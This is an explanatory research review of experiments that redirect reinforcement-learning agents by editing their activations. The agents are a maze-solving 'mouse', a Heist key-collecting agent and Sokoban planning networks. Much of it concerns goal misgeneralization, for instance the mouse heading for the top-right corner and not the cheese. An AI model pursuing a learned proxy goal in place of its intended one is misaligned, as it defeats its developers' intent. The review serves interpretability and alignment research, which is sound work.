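The third feature, straight-line distance, is odd because an efficient route planner would use the number of steps instead. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the mouse partly by being close to it in the picture, even with a wall in between. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886) and their effects are hard to separate. The team is more cautious about the effect of straight-line distance than about the effect of steps.

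The goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner also don't explain everything the mouse does. In the maze the team used most often as an example, it tends to settle on the right-hand side, well below the corner. The team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later concluded that the network's goals were more complicated than the two they had expected.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

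A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere, and that the positive values moved with the cheese. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to the cheese and had no other obvious effect. The team inspected the other channels by eye and found ten more that followed the cheese.

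The eleven channels might also carry other information, such as where the walls are. To find out, Mini and colleagues swapped activations between mazes:

1. Run the network on a second maze and record the eleven channels.
2. Run it on the original maze as far as the layer that contains those channels.
3. Replace the eleven channels with the recorded ones and let the network finish its calculation.

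If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as though the cheese had moved there.

The team tried this in 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze's cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice largely through the position of the cheese, but the 11% suggests that they also carry a little other information. The direction of the change also depended on where the second maze's cheese was. The mouse tended to go to the top right if that cheese was near there, but it usually went there even if the cheese was in the bottom right.

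A second version of the test gave a less impressive result. This time the team measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square in 30 mazes. For comparison, they also swapped eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

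As expected, moving the cheese matters only for the channels that follow it. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese stays in the same place, and that remaining effect, 0.88%, is larger than the other channels produce under either condition. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the cheese's position matters less than it should if these channels carried no other information. They suggest they may have picked channels with unusually large effects in general. They also point out that the same average could come from many tiny changes or from a few large ones at important squares. This second point seems reasonable, since most squares in a maze are not forks, and a mouse in a corridor has only one sensible way to go.

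### Changing one number

The team's simplest edit changed a single activation in channel 55, which normally has values of about 0.6 where the cheese is. They picked a destination, set the corresponding activation to +5.5 before every move, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. They chose 5.5 by trying various strengths on one maze. Because the channel is 16 squares wide and the maze is 25, each activation corresponds to an area of the maze rather than an exact square.

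In many cases the mouse ignored the real cheese and walked to the new destination. It found its way through the walls without further training, so the edit left at least some of its maze-solving skill intact. In other cases the mouse still went to the top right, and in some mazes its most likely route didn't change at all. The edit generally worked better for destinations in the upper part of a maze than in the lower part.

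Mini and colleagues also edited all eleven channels at once, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. To compare the edits, they took the cheese out of the maze and aimed the mouse at every open square in turn. They scored each attempt by its normalized path probability:

P = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

Here *t* is the number of steps on the direct route from the start to the destination, and *p*₁ to *p*ₜ are the probabilities that the network gives to the correct move at each step. Their product is the chance that the mouse walks the route without a wrong move or pause. Taking the *t*-th root gives the geometric mean, a typical probability per step, so that long routes don't score lower just because they have more steps.

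On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Maps of the other results show that the unedited network does worse than with either edit, scoring highest near the route from the bottom left to the top right, and that putting real cheese on the target square works better than any edit. The network must therefore also track the cheese outside these eleven channels.

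### Why the score is not a success rate

A score of 0.647 is a probability per step, so it doesn't mean that the mouse reached its destination about two times in three. If the mouse has a 0.647 chance of making the right move at each of ten steps, its chance of walking straight to the destination is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. At 0.695 per step, the chance is about 2.6%, so the small difference between the two edits' scores would roughly double the chance of a perfect ten-step walk.

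The score can also be high when one wrong turn almost always takes the mouse off the route. Suppose a route has 20 steps, and the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.99 at 19 of them but only 0.01 at the remaining step, a fork. It follows the whole route less than 1% of the time, but the score is about 0.79, higher than the average for either edit.

The mouse can still reach its destination if its chance of a perfect walk is low. For example, a mouse that makes the right move 64.7% of the time and otherwise stays put will always get there eventually. The score is useful for comparing edits on the same squares, but it doesn't measure how often the mouse reached its destination.

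Mini and colleagues, this time editing the seven most effective channels, found that the edits worked less well for target squares farther from the direct route between the start and the top-right corner. The average score was about 0.9 for squares on the route, below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it, and around 0.2 for squares 50 steps away, which is what a mouse would score by picking one of its five actions at random. The edited network still did better than the unedited one at every distance, and its score was up to about five times as high for some squares near the route.

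The mouse also often ignores real cheese that is far from the top-right corner, so an edit that imitates the signs of cheese probably can't attract the mouse to places where real cheese wouldn't.

### An edit with a success rate

A July 2023 follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, did count how often the mouse reached the cheese. It examined the network's last convolutional layer, where many channels each seem to correspond to a direction of movement. For example, high values in channel 121 are associated with moving up.

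When the cheese is in its old 5×5 region, a high total in channel 121 almost always means that the way to the cheese is up. When the cheese is outside that region, the total is often high because the way to the top-right corner is up. In mazes where the cheese was outside the region and the total was high at the decision square, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese.

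The experiment compared the original network with a copy in which channel 121 was always zero, using 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The original reached the cheese in 40% of mazes and the edited copy in 52%. In 15.7% of mazes only the edited copy succeeded, and in 3.5% only the original did. The mazes were 15×15 because in 25×25 mazes the mouse almost never reaches cheese in that corner.

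This edit removes an upward push rather than giving the mouse a destination. It helps because a mouse looking for cheese in the bottom right seldom needs to go up, and it would presumably hurt in mazes where the cheese was at the top. An edit can therefore raise the success rate by correcting a directional bias, without changing the network's goal.

### The cheese vector

The team had found another way to influence the mouse before they discovered channel 55. They made a steering vector from two runs on the same maze with the mouse at the start, one with the cheese present and one without it, using the same layer halfway through the network:

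cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

The cheese vector has 32,768 numbers. If the layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, subtracting the second pair from the first would give a cheese vector of (1, 1).

Subtracting this vector while the mouse is at the start must make the network act as if there were no cheese, because the result is exactly the activations from the run without cheese. But the team kept subtracting the same vector as the mouse moved through the maze. The picture changed at every step, so the subtraction was no longer guaranteed to have this effect.

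The edit still lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes, and the mouse mostly went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of a similar size to the activations made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the network.

Adding the cheese vector, however, made almost no difference. This was surprising because adding a vector that represented a general drive to find cheese should have strengthened that drive. Grietzer suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then prevent the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would change little because the network already detected the cheese.

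If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in about the same place. Mini and colleagues found that vectors often transferred if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, even when the walls were different. A vector from a maze with the cheese elsewhere usually did nothing. Subtracting the vector should also have the same effect as removing the cheese. The mouse's behaviour was practically identical either way in some mazes, but it differed in at least one, so hiding the cheese can't be the whole explanation.

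### The top-right vector

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, wanted to know whether the cheese vector was a fluke. Turner had looked for other vectors in January 2023 but found none. Then Grietzer noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right of a maze if the open squares there reached closer to the corner of the picture.

Turner made a second steering vector from two runs, one in an ordinary maze and the other in a copy with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top-right corner. The mouse was at the start in both.

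top-right vector = activations with the corridor − activations without it

Adding this vector in the original maze, which has no such corridor, made the mouse more likely to go to the top right. In the example maze where the mouse had settled well below the corner, the full vector sent it all the way up, while half the vector had a small effect. The mouse still behaved mostly sensibly when Turner added ten times the vector, but at twenty times its behaviour broke down and it tended to go down or left. In some mazes, particularly small ones, the vector had no effect.

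Subtracting the top-right vector didn't make the mouse avoid the top right, and Turner had no explanation for this. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector both have strong effects, while the reverse operations do almost nothing.

The top-right vector transfers between mazes more easily than the cheese vector, perhaps because the top right is in the same part of every picture. A vector from one large maze worked well in several others. Vectors from small mazes could have strange effects in larger ones, such as drawing the mouse to the middle.

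Turner also tried both edits together, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, much as expected from the separate effects. The network hadn't been trained to handle such additions, and the team was surprised that they didn't interfere with each other.

The cheese vector also worked on most of the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner had given an 80% chance that it would clearly work on at least half of them. The result was less clean for network 14 and ambiguous for network 2, which rarely goes out of its way for cheese. Network 1 never does, so it had no cheese-seeking to remove.

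## Did the edits change the maze agent's goal, its belief or its search?

Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing a single number in the network. The edit may have given the mouse a new goal, or it may have left the mouse looking for cheese but mistaken about where the cheese was. Either could be true even if the network never searches for a route.

### Belief or motivation?

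Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader commenting on their post asked why they didn't simply call it the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's belief about its location but not its desire for cheese, and channel 55 does change when the cheese moves.

Much of the evidence supports the view that the edits changed the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, rather than its goal. The team concluded that subtracting the cheese vector probably stops the network from seeing cheese at one location. The edited mouse also neglects the same parts of the maze as the unedited one. One team member's rough guess was that, in the largest mazes, changing about eleven activations would get the mouse to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. A mouse with the new goal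 of reaching a particular square would have no obvious reason to neglect the bottom right, unless it navigates worse there.

Other experiments on game-playing agents also turned out to be about perception. Mini and colleagues mention that Jacob Hilton and others had earlier used small edits to blind an agent in CoinRun to particular objects. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* traced an apparent preference for one kind of goal to how the agents detected that goal.

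On the other hand, subtracting the cheese vector and hiding the cheese lead to different behaviour in a few mazes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team computed the vector only for the mouse's starting square, so elsewhere subtracting it may just erase the cheese imperfectly.

The team's better argument comes from channel 42. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. In one reply, the team said that each channel seems to start its own computation, which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. If all the mouse's decisions relied on a single belief about the cheese, it shouldn't matter so much which channel carries the false information. But this doesn't show that the channels are goals, since several drives could each rely on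 a separate map of where the cheese is.

Turner didn't really dispute that the channel tracks the cheese's location, but counted changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is as one way of changing its motivation. "Cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards some area of the maze, which follows the cheese if there is any. Any motivation must consist of simpler parts that aren't motivations, so anyone who looks at one part will naturally wonder where the motivation is.

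The reader accepted this but thought the distinction mattered for control. A false belief is enough to direct a mouse that always goes to the cheese. With a cleverer agent that makes complicated plans, it would be hard to know which false belief leads to the behaviour one wants, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Someone could perhaps convince a cheese-seeking agent that doing this makes cheese appear, but the agent would presumably stop when no cheese appeared. Editing the agent's values would avoid this problem.

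Turner agreed, and added that retargeting the search of a very advanced AI didn't seem very practical anyway. Turner mainly wanted to learn from the project how training builds motivations. So Turner, at least, was not offering the maze result as a first step towards Wentworth's proposal.

The obvious test for telling a belief from a goal, letting the agent look again to see whether it corrects itself, doesn't work here. The network has no memory, so it builds its representation of the maze from scratch before each move, and the team repeated the edit each time. If they stopped, the mouse would return to its old behaviour whether the edit had changed a belief or a goal.

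Another reader suggested subtracting the cheese vector at each layer in turn, which might be a better test. At the input layer, this just deletes the cheese from the picture. Subtracting it at later layers should have the same effect as long as the network is still identifying what the picture shows. The layer where the effect stops would be where the network has begun to plan its moves, or at least to choose them.

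### One goal or several?

Turner sees the mouse as having several goals that depend on context. This view comes from shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent a collection of drives ("shards"), each strongest in situations like those where it led to reward in the past. On this view, cheese near the top right attracts the mouse more because the mouse used to find it there. Turner also predicted from the theory, before the project began, that the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter as well as the number of steps.

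The mixture of goals is more surprising given how the network was rewarded. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region, so a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed it. Turner took the mouse's tendency to go to the corner as evidence that training doesn't simply select the goal that earns the most reward, since such training should have taught the mouse to go to the cheese wherever it was. A reader doubted that anyone believed training works that way, since it would also imply that networks should just memorise their training mazes.

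Few people seem to have expected a single goal. Before publishing, the team invited readers to predict what it would find inside the network. Of the four who gave a probability that the network had one objective that it "plans" over in some reasonable sense, three said 10% and one said 0.5%. They were divided between several context-dependent goals and "something else weirder", to which they gave between 30% and 99%.

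*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests how several goals could produce one move. Some components raise the score of the action that leads to the cheese, others raise the score of the action that leads to the corner, and the last layers add up these contributions. If the total for the corner is larger, the mouse goes there. Turner thought this was basically the shard picture.

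The same follow-up offers a "wild guess" about where the corner goal came from. The mouse may have first learned to go to the corner, because that was a good start, and then gradually learned to go to the cheese. On this account, training ended once the mouse succeeded every time, before the old goal had disappeared. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) later made this more plausible. It studied over 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence and found that goals learned early can persist and influence later ones. The maze agent had only one task, so the comparison isn't exact.

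The mouse might instead have one goal, the cheese, and treat the corner as a step on the way. Trim and Grayston (2024) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* by placing the mouse in the top-right corner, far from the cheese. If the corner were only a step, the mouse should then have headed for the cheese. But it moved down with a probability of about 51%, and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%. This was a single maze, but the result counts against a plan to reach the corner first and then the cheese.

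Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in other simple environments also generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice of goal was often inexplicable. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behaviour or from its internal states. If they are right, there may be no fact about how many goals the mouse has. Even then, a description that includes the corner predicts the mouse's behaviour better than "it wants cheese" does.

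### Was there a search to redirect?

An agent with several goals could still search, using the same route planner for all of them. But Turner doubted that this network had a route planner. When a reader asked whether a larger network or more training might produce something like A*, Turner replied that this was "basically ruled out" without a substantial change to the architecture, because search is very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks.

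The difficulty is that a convolutional layer passes information only a short distance. A flood fill is a simple search that starts at the goal and spreads outwards, giving each square its number of steps from the goal. In the small maze from the first section, with the goal at C1, it gives 1 to C2, 2 to B2, 3 to A2, 4 to A1 and A3, and 5 to B1. An agent at A1 compares its two neighbours, A2 with 3 and B1 with 5, and goes down to A2.

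The flood fill needs a new round of calculation for each step it spreads. The maze network has only 15 convolutional layers, while the shortest possible route between opposite corners of a 25×25 maze takes 48 steps. The network shrinks its picture of the maze as it goes, so later layers cover more of the maze at once, but the shrinking also blurs the walls. A network with loops could repeat the same layers until the fill had spread far enough. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a convolutional network with such loops that does build plans, in the box-pushing game Sokoban.

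Trim and Grayston found what they thought might be the start of a flood fill in the maze network's second convolutional layer. One pattern of activations seemed to spread from the mouse along a path to the right, and another along a path going up. They said the patterns were fuzzy and needed further investigation. Even if they are right, a fill that spreads only a few squares may help the mouse choose its next move without finding a whole route.

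They also wondered whether the network removes short dead ends from its representation of the maze by the halfway point. This would be another way to solve a maze without loops. The rule blocks any square with only one open neighbour, unless it contains the mouse or the cheese, and repeats until nothing changes. With the mouse at A1 and the cheese at C1, the rule blocks B1 and A3 and leaves only the route A1, A2, B2, C2, C1. With the cheese at A3, it blocks B1 and C1, then C2, then B2, and leaves A1, A2, A3.

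This procedure never compares two routes, so it isn't a search in the sense used here. It is still perfectly retargetable, because changing the one number that marks the cheese's location makes it produce the correct route to the new location. Nobody has shown that the maze network works this way. But a network that did would respond to the channel 55 edit just as well as one that ran a flood fill, so we can't tell from the mouse's response which of the two the maze network resembles.

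This is why the maze result is weak evidence that edits can redirect search. It would be stronger if researchers had first found the network evaluating alternative routes, then shown that the edit changed which one it selected. The mazes are also a poor test of this because they have no loops, so the network never has to compare a short route with a long one.

### The DreamerV3 bet

The reader who had asked about A* suspected that the mouse's odd mixture of goals came from a weak agent, and suggested repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its environment as well as a policy. Its three networks model the environment, evaluate situations and choose actions. The model is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next.

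Turner didn't think the original network was too weak. It found the cheese in nearly every training maze, and a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to. The team had also retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares, an area that covers the whole of a smaller maze, sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

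They both predicted how often DreamerV3 would reach the cheese in test mazes. In the team's first analysis, the original network reached it 69% of the time.

| DreamerV3's success rate in test mazes | The reader | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Above 69% | expected this | would not be surprised |
| Above 90% | even odds | would be somewhat surprised |
| Above 99% | about 20% | would be very surprised |

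Turner and the reader agreed on more than the table shows. Both expected DreamerV3 to learn faster and thought something like the cheese vector would probably still work. The reader expected most of the statistical patterns in the mouse's choices to disappear, mainly because the mouse would reach the cheese much more often. Turner said the case would be substantially different if DreamerV3 used its model to plan while running. The reader answered that DreamerV3 has no hand-coded tree search at that stage.

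The reader offered to bet on the result or pay a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment. Nobody appears to have published a result.

A high success rate would show that a different training method can produce a more consistent goal, but not that the agent searches. In a maze without loops, an agent with some memory can reach every square by following the right-hand wall, so it could find the cheese every time without planning. Researchers would also have to check how direct its routes were and look inside the network.

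### Keys, locks and a gem

A 2026 follow-up study at the University of Cape Town tried to redirect an agent that has several things to find. It used Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze task, in which the agent has to reach a gem that may be behind up to three locks. The agent must collect the blue key, then the green, then the red, because each opens the way to the next stage. The network had five convolutional layers instead of 15 and trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

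The main test was a cross-shaped maze with no locks. One of its four arms contained the gem, and each of the others contained a key of a different colour. The agent didn't need any keys and could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Like the mouse that goes to the corner, it had kept a habit that used to lead to reward.

The Heist network mostly uses the same channels for everything, although the maze network's cheese-following channels might suggest that it would have separate ones for each key. When the experimenter put different items at the end of the same corridor, the activations followed almost the same pattern over time, but at a higher or lower level depending on the item. In two of the layers, the correlations between these patterns averaged 0.956 and 0.931.

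This suggested a very crude edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In the fourth convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. Steering vectors like those used on the mouse gave much less precise control. With extreme offsets, the agent more often failed to collect anything, but it generally still found its way to an item.

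The reason may be that the network uses negative activations to mark places where the agent still has to go. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end, with a jump each time the agent collected something. Adding 4.8 everywhere makes the activations look more like those from later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green one. If this is right, the agent moves on to the green key because the edit gives it a false belief about how far it has got, and its overall goal may be the same as before.

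The red key doesn't fit this explanation, because subtracting a number should make the game look less advanced and so favour the blue key. The researcher could only suggest some sort of wraparound effect. The best offset for the red key also differed between layers. It was negative in the fourth layer but +0.30 in the second, where it worked 75% of the time. Offsets in the first layer were the best at sending the agent to the gem, but even those worked only 50% of the time. An experimenter can find working offsets by trial and error, but can't easily predict which item a given offset will lead to.

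The experimenter controlled the agent most reliably by setting the activations to zero in the regions of the layer that corresponded to three of the arms. The agent then went to the remaining arm in every test, although the edit put no obstacle in its way. When the experimenter moved the items around, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough.

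This edit affects places regardless of what they contain. It resembles the third of the four changes described in the first section, in which an experimenter removes some squares from consideration. It can keep the agent out of an arm of the maze, but it doesn't make the green key the agent's goal.

Linear probes gave some evidence that the network identifies its next item before it chooses a direction. They predicted the item from the third convolutional layer with 99.3% accuracy, but predicted the direction of movement best from a later layer, with 67.3% accuracy. That order would explain why edits to the convolutional layers can change the agent's destination without disrupting its movement.

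Results from both agents show that navigation skill can survive a change of target, which Xu's Stockfish example showed was not guaranteed. Much of what the mouse has learned about walls and corridors evidently works for more than one destination, although it works best near the route to the top-right corner. The Heist result is weaker evidence on this point, despite its high percentages, because choosing another arm of a cross requires very little navigation.

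The experiments also gave neither agent a new kind of goal, such as visiting every dead end. The Heist agent had collected green and red keys throughout its training, and the mouse went to new places only because the network treated them as if they contained cheese.

### Edits outside the normal range

Many of these edits used activations that the networks would rarely or never produce themselves. The maze team's edit to channel 55 was roughly nine times the value that normally marks the cheese. When the Heist researcher changed single channels at a single location, most of the changes that redirected the agent needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity.

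Setting an activation to an extreme value can make a normally unimportant connection affect the agent's behavior. Suppose a later part of the maze network multiplies the activation in channel 55 by 0.05 and adds the result to its total. At the normal value of 0.6, the connection contributes 0.03, which may be too little to affect anything. At the edited value of 5.5, it contributes 0.275, which could decide the next move. The experimenter would then be able to control the agent without having found how it normally chooses where to go.

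The Cape Town researcher says the offsets reliably redirect the agent but may not use the same pathway as its normal choice of target. The researcher therefore gives more weight to the experiments that set activations to zero, because zero is within the normal range for that network.

Zero isn't always a safe choice, however. In the last convolutional layer of the maze network, channel 121 is often close to zero, so switching it off is a fairly mild change. But *Localizing goal misgeneralization* notes that channel 7 in the same layer normally varies between about 20 and 55, so setting it to zero puts the network in a state it never encounters. When the experimenter zeroed 16 important channels at once, the mouse's behaviour changed a lot, but it would still have gone to the cheese. That result is hard to interpret.

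The swaps between mazes are less open to this objection, because every value in them came from a normal run of the same network. The combination can still be unnatural, since eleven channels may indicate cheese on the left while the rest of the network has information from a picture with cheese on the right. The zeroed arms in Heist have the same problem, because the picture still shows a key in a place that the edited activations mark as finished.

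## Can networks that are known to plan be sent to new goals?

The maze network may never have compared two routes, so redirecting it provides little evidence about search. Networks that play Sokoban show much better evidence of planning. In this puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes around a small warehouse and onto four marked squares. (Players call these squares targets, but we use "marked squares" to avoid confusion with the target of a search.) The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level impossible.

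### A network that plans before it moves

The best-studied Sokoban network is a deep repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Like the maze network, it is convolutional, so its activations keep the layout of the board. The maze network has no loops or memory, but the DRC runs the same three layers three times before each move, for nine layers of calculation in a row, and carries activations over to the next move. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, without giving it any planning code or a model of how the game works.

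Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They guessed that it would keep track of two things for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The team trained linear probes to read these values from the 32 activations at a square in a given layer. For boxes that the agent would later push up, a probe on the second layer scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A probe given only what was on the square scored 0.

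When the team drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. The routes grew over the first few moves, several at a time, both forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. Some early routes were impossible, for instance because the agent couldn't get behind a box to push it. Longer, workable routes usually replaced these. If the routes of two boxes led to the same marked square, one of them switched to another square.

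The plans also improve when the network has more time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its decoded plan became a better predictor of its later actions. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. The agent could solve at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed to wait one step for four squares, two steps for ten and three steps for fourteen. This is what you would expect if a route has to extend back along the corridor before it can conflict with the bad push.

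*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that agents often make this extra time for themselves. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs it reward. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that most of them serve to give the network more time to plan.

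Both teams also report evidence of plans in a Sokoban network without loops, so networks may not need loops to form plans. This somewhat weakens Turner's view that the maze network's architecture practically ruled out search. But finding a stored plan is weaker evidence than finding a search, because a network might produce a plan without comparing it with others.

### Sending the agent the long way round

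Bush and colleagues then used the probes to write to the network. To make the network represent a particular answer at a square, the team took the weights *w* that the probe uses for that answer and added them to the activations *g* there:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

This raises the probe's score for that answer from *w*·*g* to *w*·*g* + *w*·*w*. If a square had only two activations, (0.5, 0), and the weights were (1, 2), the score would go from 0.5 to 5.5.

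They tested this on two sets of 200 levels, each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-built levels. In the first set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the second, it could push one of the boxes along a short route or a long one. Without the edit, the agent takes the short route. The edit wrote "never" on the squares of the short route at every step, and wrote an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. They counted a success only if the agent took the long route and solved the level.

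As a control, they repeated the edits with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls worked surprisingly often, and in the walking levels their success varied greatly between sets of random weights. The agent has only two routes, so disturbing the short one is presumably sometimes enough to send it down the other. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random weights hardly ever worked there.

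The edits were less successful without the "never" marks, especially in the walking levels. Much of the control over walking therefore came from closing the short path, which resembles the edit that kept the Heist agent out of three arms of its maze.

Still, this is better evidence of a redirected search than anything from the maze network. The team first found that the network builds and revises routes, then showed in examples that editing a few squares made it build a different complete route, which the agent followed to the end.

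Another experiment shows how the rest of the planning adapts to an edit. The team made 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. They wrote a single arrow at the mouth of the corridor to represent the agent walking in that way. With the right layer and strength, the agent then often moved the nearby box out of the way and solved the level, although the arrow did not represent any movement of that box. This worked well at the second layer, where an arrow representing a push of the box worked no better than random weights. At the third layer, the arrow for the box worked much better than the arrow for the agent. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its plans at or just after the second layer, so it misses a conflict written in later.

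### How the routes grow

In 2025, a team led by Taufeeque worked out much of the mechanism behind these plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* shows that the network stores its plan in a form simple enough to read without probes. Some channels stand for directions, so a high activation in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. The plan develops through small grids of weights, called kernels, that the network applies at every square:

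1. Some kernels respond to boxes and marked squares, and start short pieces of route beside them.
2. Others extend each piece one square at a time. They extend it more strongly straight ahead than round a corner.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a piece of route and erase it, so that another can grow.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

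The team tested this by erasing what 59 route-carrying channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. In another test, they blocked the negative activations at a wall, and the network planned a route through it.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought the network was probably not searching, though with low confidence. They defined search much as the first section does, and they found no sign that the network held several plans at once or gave each a value. The amount of waiting a level required also didn't match the number of squares A* would examine. The later work did find the network holding two routes for the same box at once, and it identified the mechanism that chooses between them. When the team cut the connections through which the directions suppress each other, both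 routes stayed active.

This seems to count as a search in the sense used here, since the network keeps alternatives and selects among them based on whether they connect a box to a marked square. The team also calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization* for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. But they can't explain what makes the agent switch from one box to another, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

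The search also favors short routes, which earn more reward because the agent loses 0.1 with every step. It does this by completing short routes first, rather than by storing and comparing the length of each route. If a route grows by one square per round from each end, a route of seven squares is complete after about four rounds and one of thirteen after about seven.

The team used this to make the agent take the longer of two such routes. They started the network with both routes already drawn, except for the last two squares of each. The network then completed both routes at the same time, the longer one happened to have the higher activation at that point, and the agent took it. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, the agent took the shorter route.

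### The route changes, but the goal doesn't

All these edits changed how the agent put boxes on marked squares, but none gave it a different goal. Bush and colleagues counted unsolved levels as failures, so their experiment couldn't have shown a new goal even if the edit had produced one. Of the four things an edit might change, these edits changed the plan but not the standard for judging plans.

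The agent's behavior after the edits stop supports this. Taufeeque and colleagues could hold the agent to a worse plan by editing its activations repeatedly, but in most cases it formed a better plan once they stopped. If the edits had given the agent a new standard, it would have had no reason to go back. This test makes sense here because the network has a memory in which a change could last, which the maze network lacked. The result isn't conclusive, because the team edited only the current square of a box, a marked square or the agent. The activations elsewhere still contradicted the edit, which may be why the old plan returned.

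Their method made the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α, which is more precise than simply adding the probe's weights. In the example with activations (0.5, 0) and weights (1, 2), reaching a score of 3 requires adding half the weights, which gives (1, 1). On difficult levels, they measured how often the edit changed the agent's next action as intended. They also gave a best-case figure, which for box directions meant trying all three alternatives and counting a success if any worked.

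| What the probe predicts | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next marked square | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The experiment in the last row comes closest to editing a goal, and its result is the weakest. Even if it had worked, it would only have changed the agent's choice among goals it already had, since the agent has to fill all four marked squares anyway. The probe was also fairly inaccurate, so the network may represent its next marked square in a way the probe missed.

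*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports much higher success rates. Editing the channels that carry box routes changed the next action 86.3% of the time, and editing a group of channels that hold only the next action changed it 99.7% of the time. However, a higher rate doesn't mean deeper control. Editing the channels just before the output is much like moving the agent by hand, because it changes the move without changing the reasons for it.

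The most impressive edit multiplied by 1.2 the weights that update and maintain the network's memory. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes normally fade before they connect. With the edit, it solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, where it had previously failed from 16×16 onward, and a more complicated level enlarged to 40×40. For boards this large, the team also had to replace the last part of the network, which only accepts the original size. Stronger edits could leave the planning stuck in a loop. The edit improved the network's planning a good deal but didn't change its goal, which was still to put boxes on marked squares.

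### Is the obstacle the game or the network?

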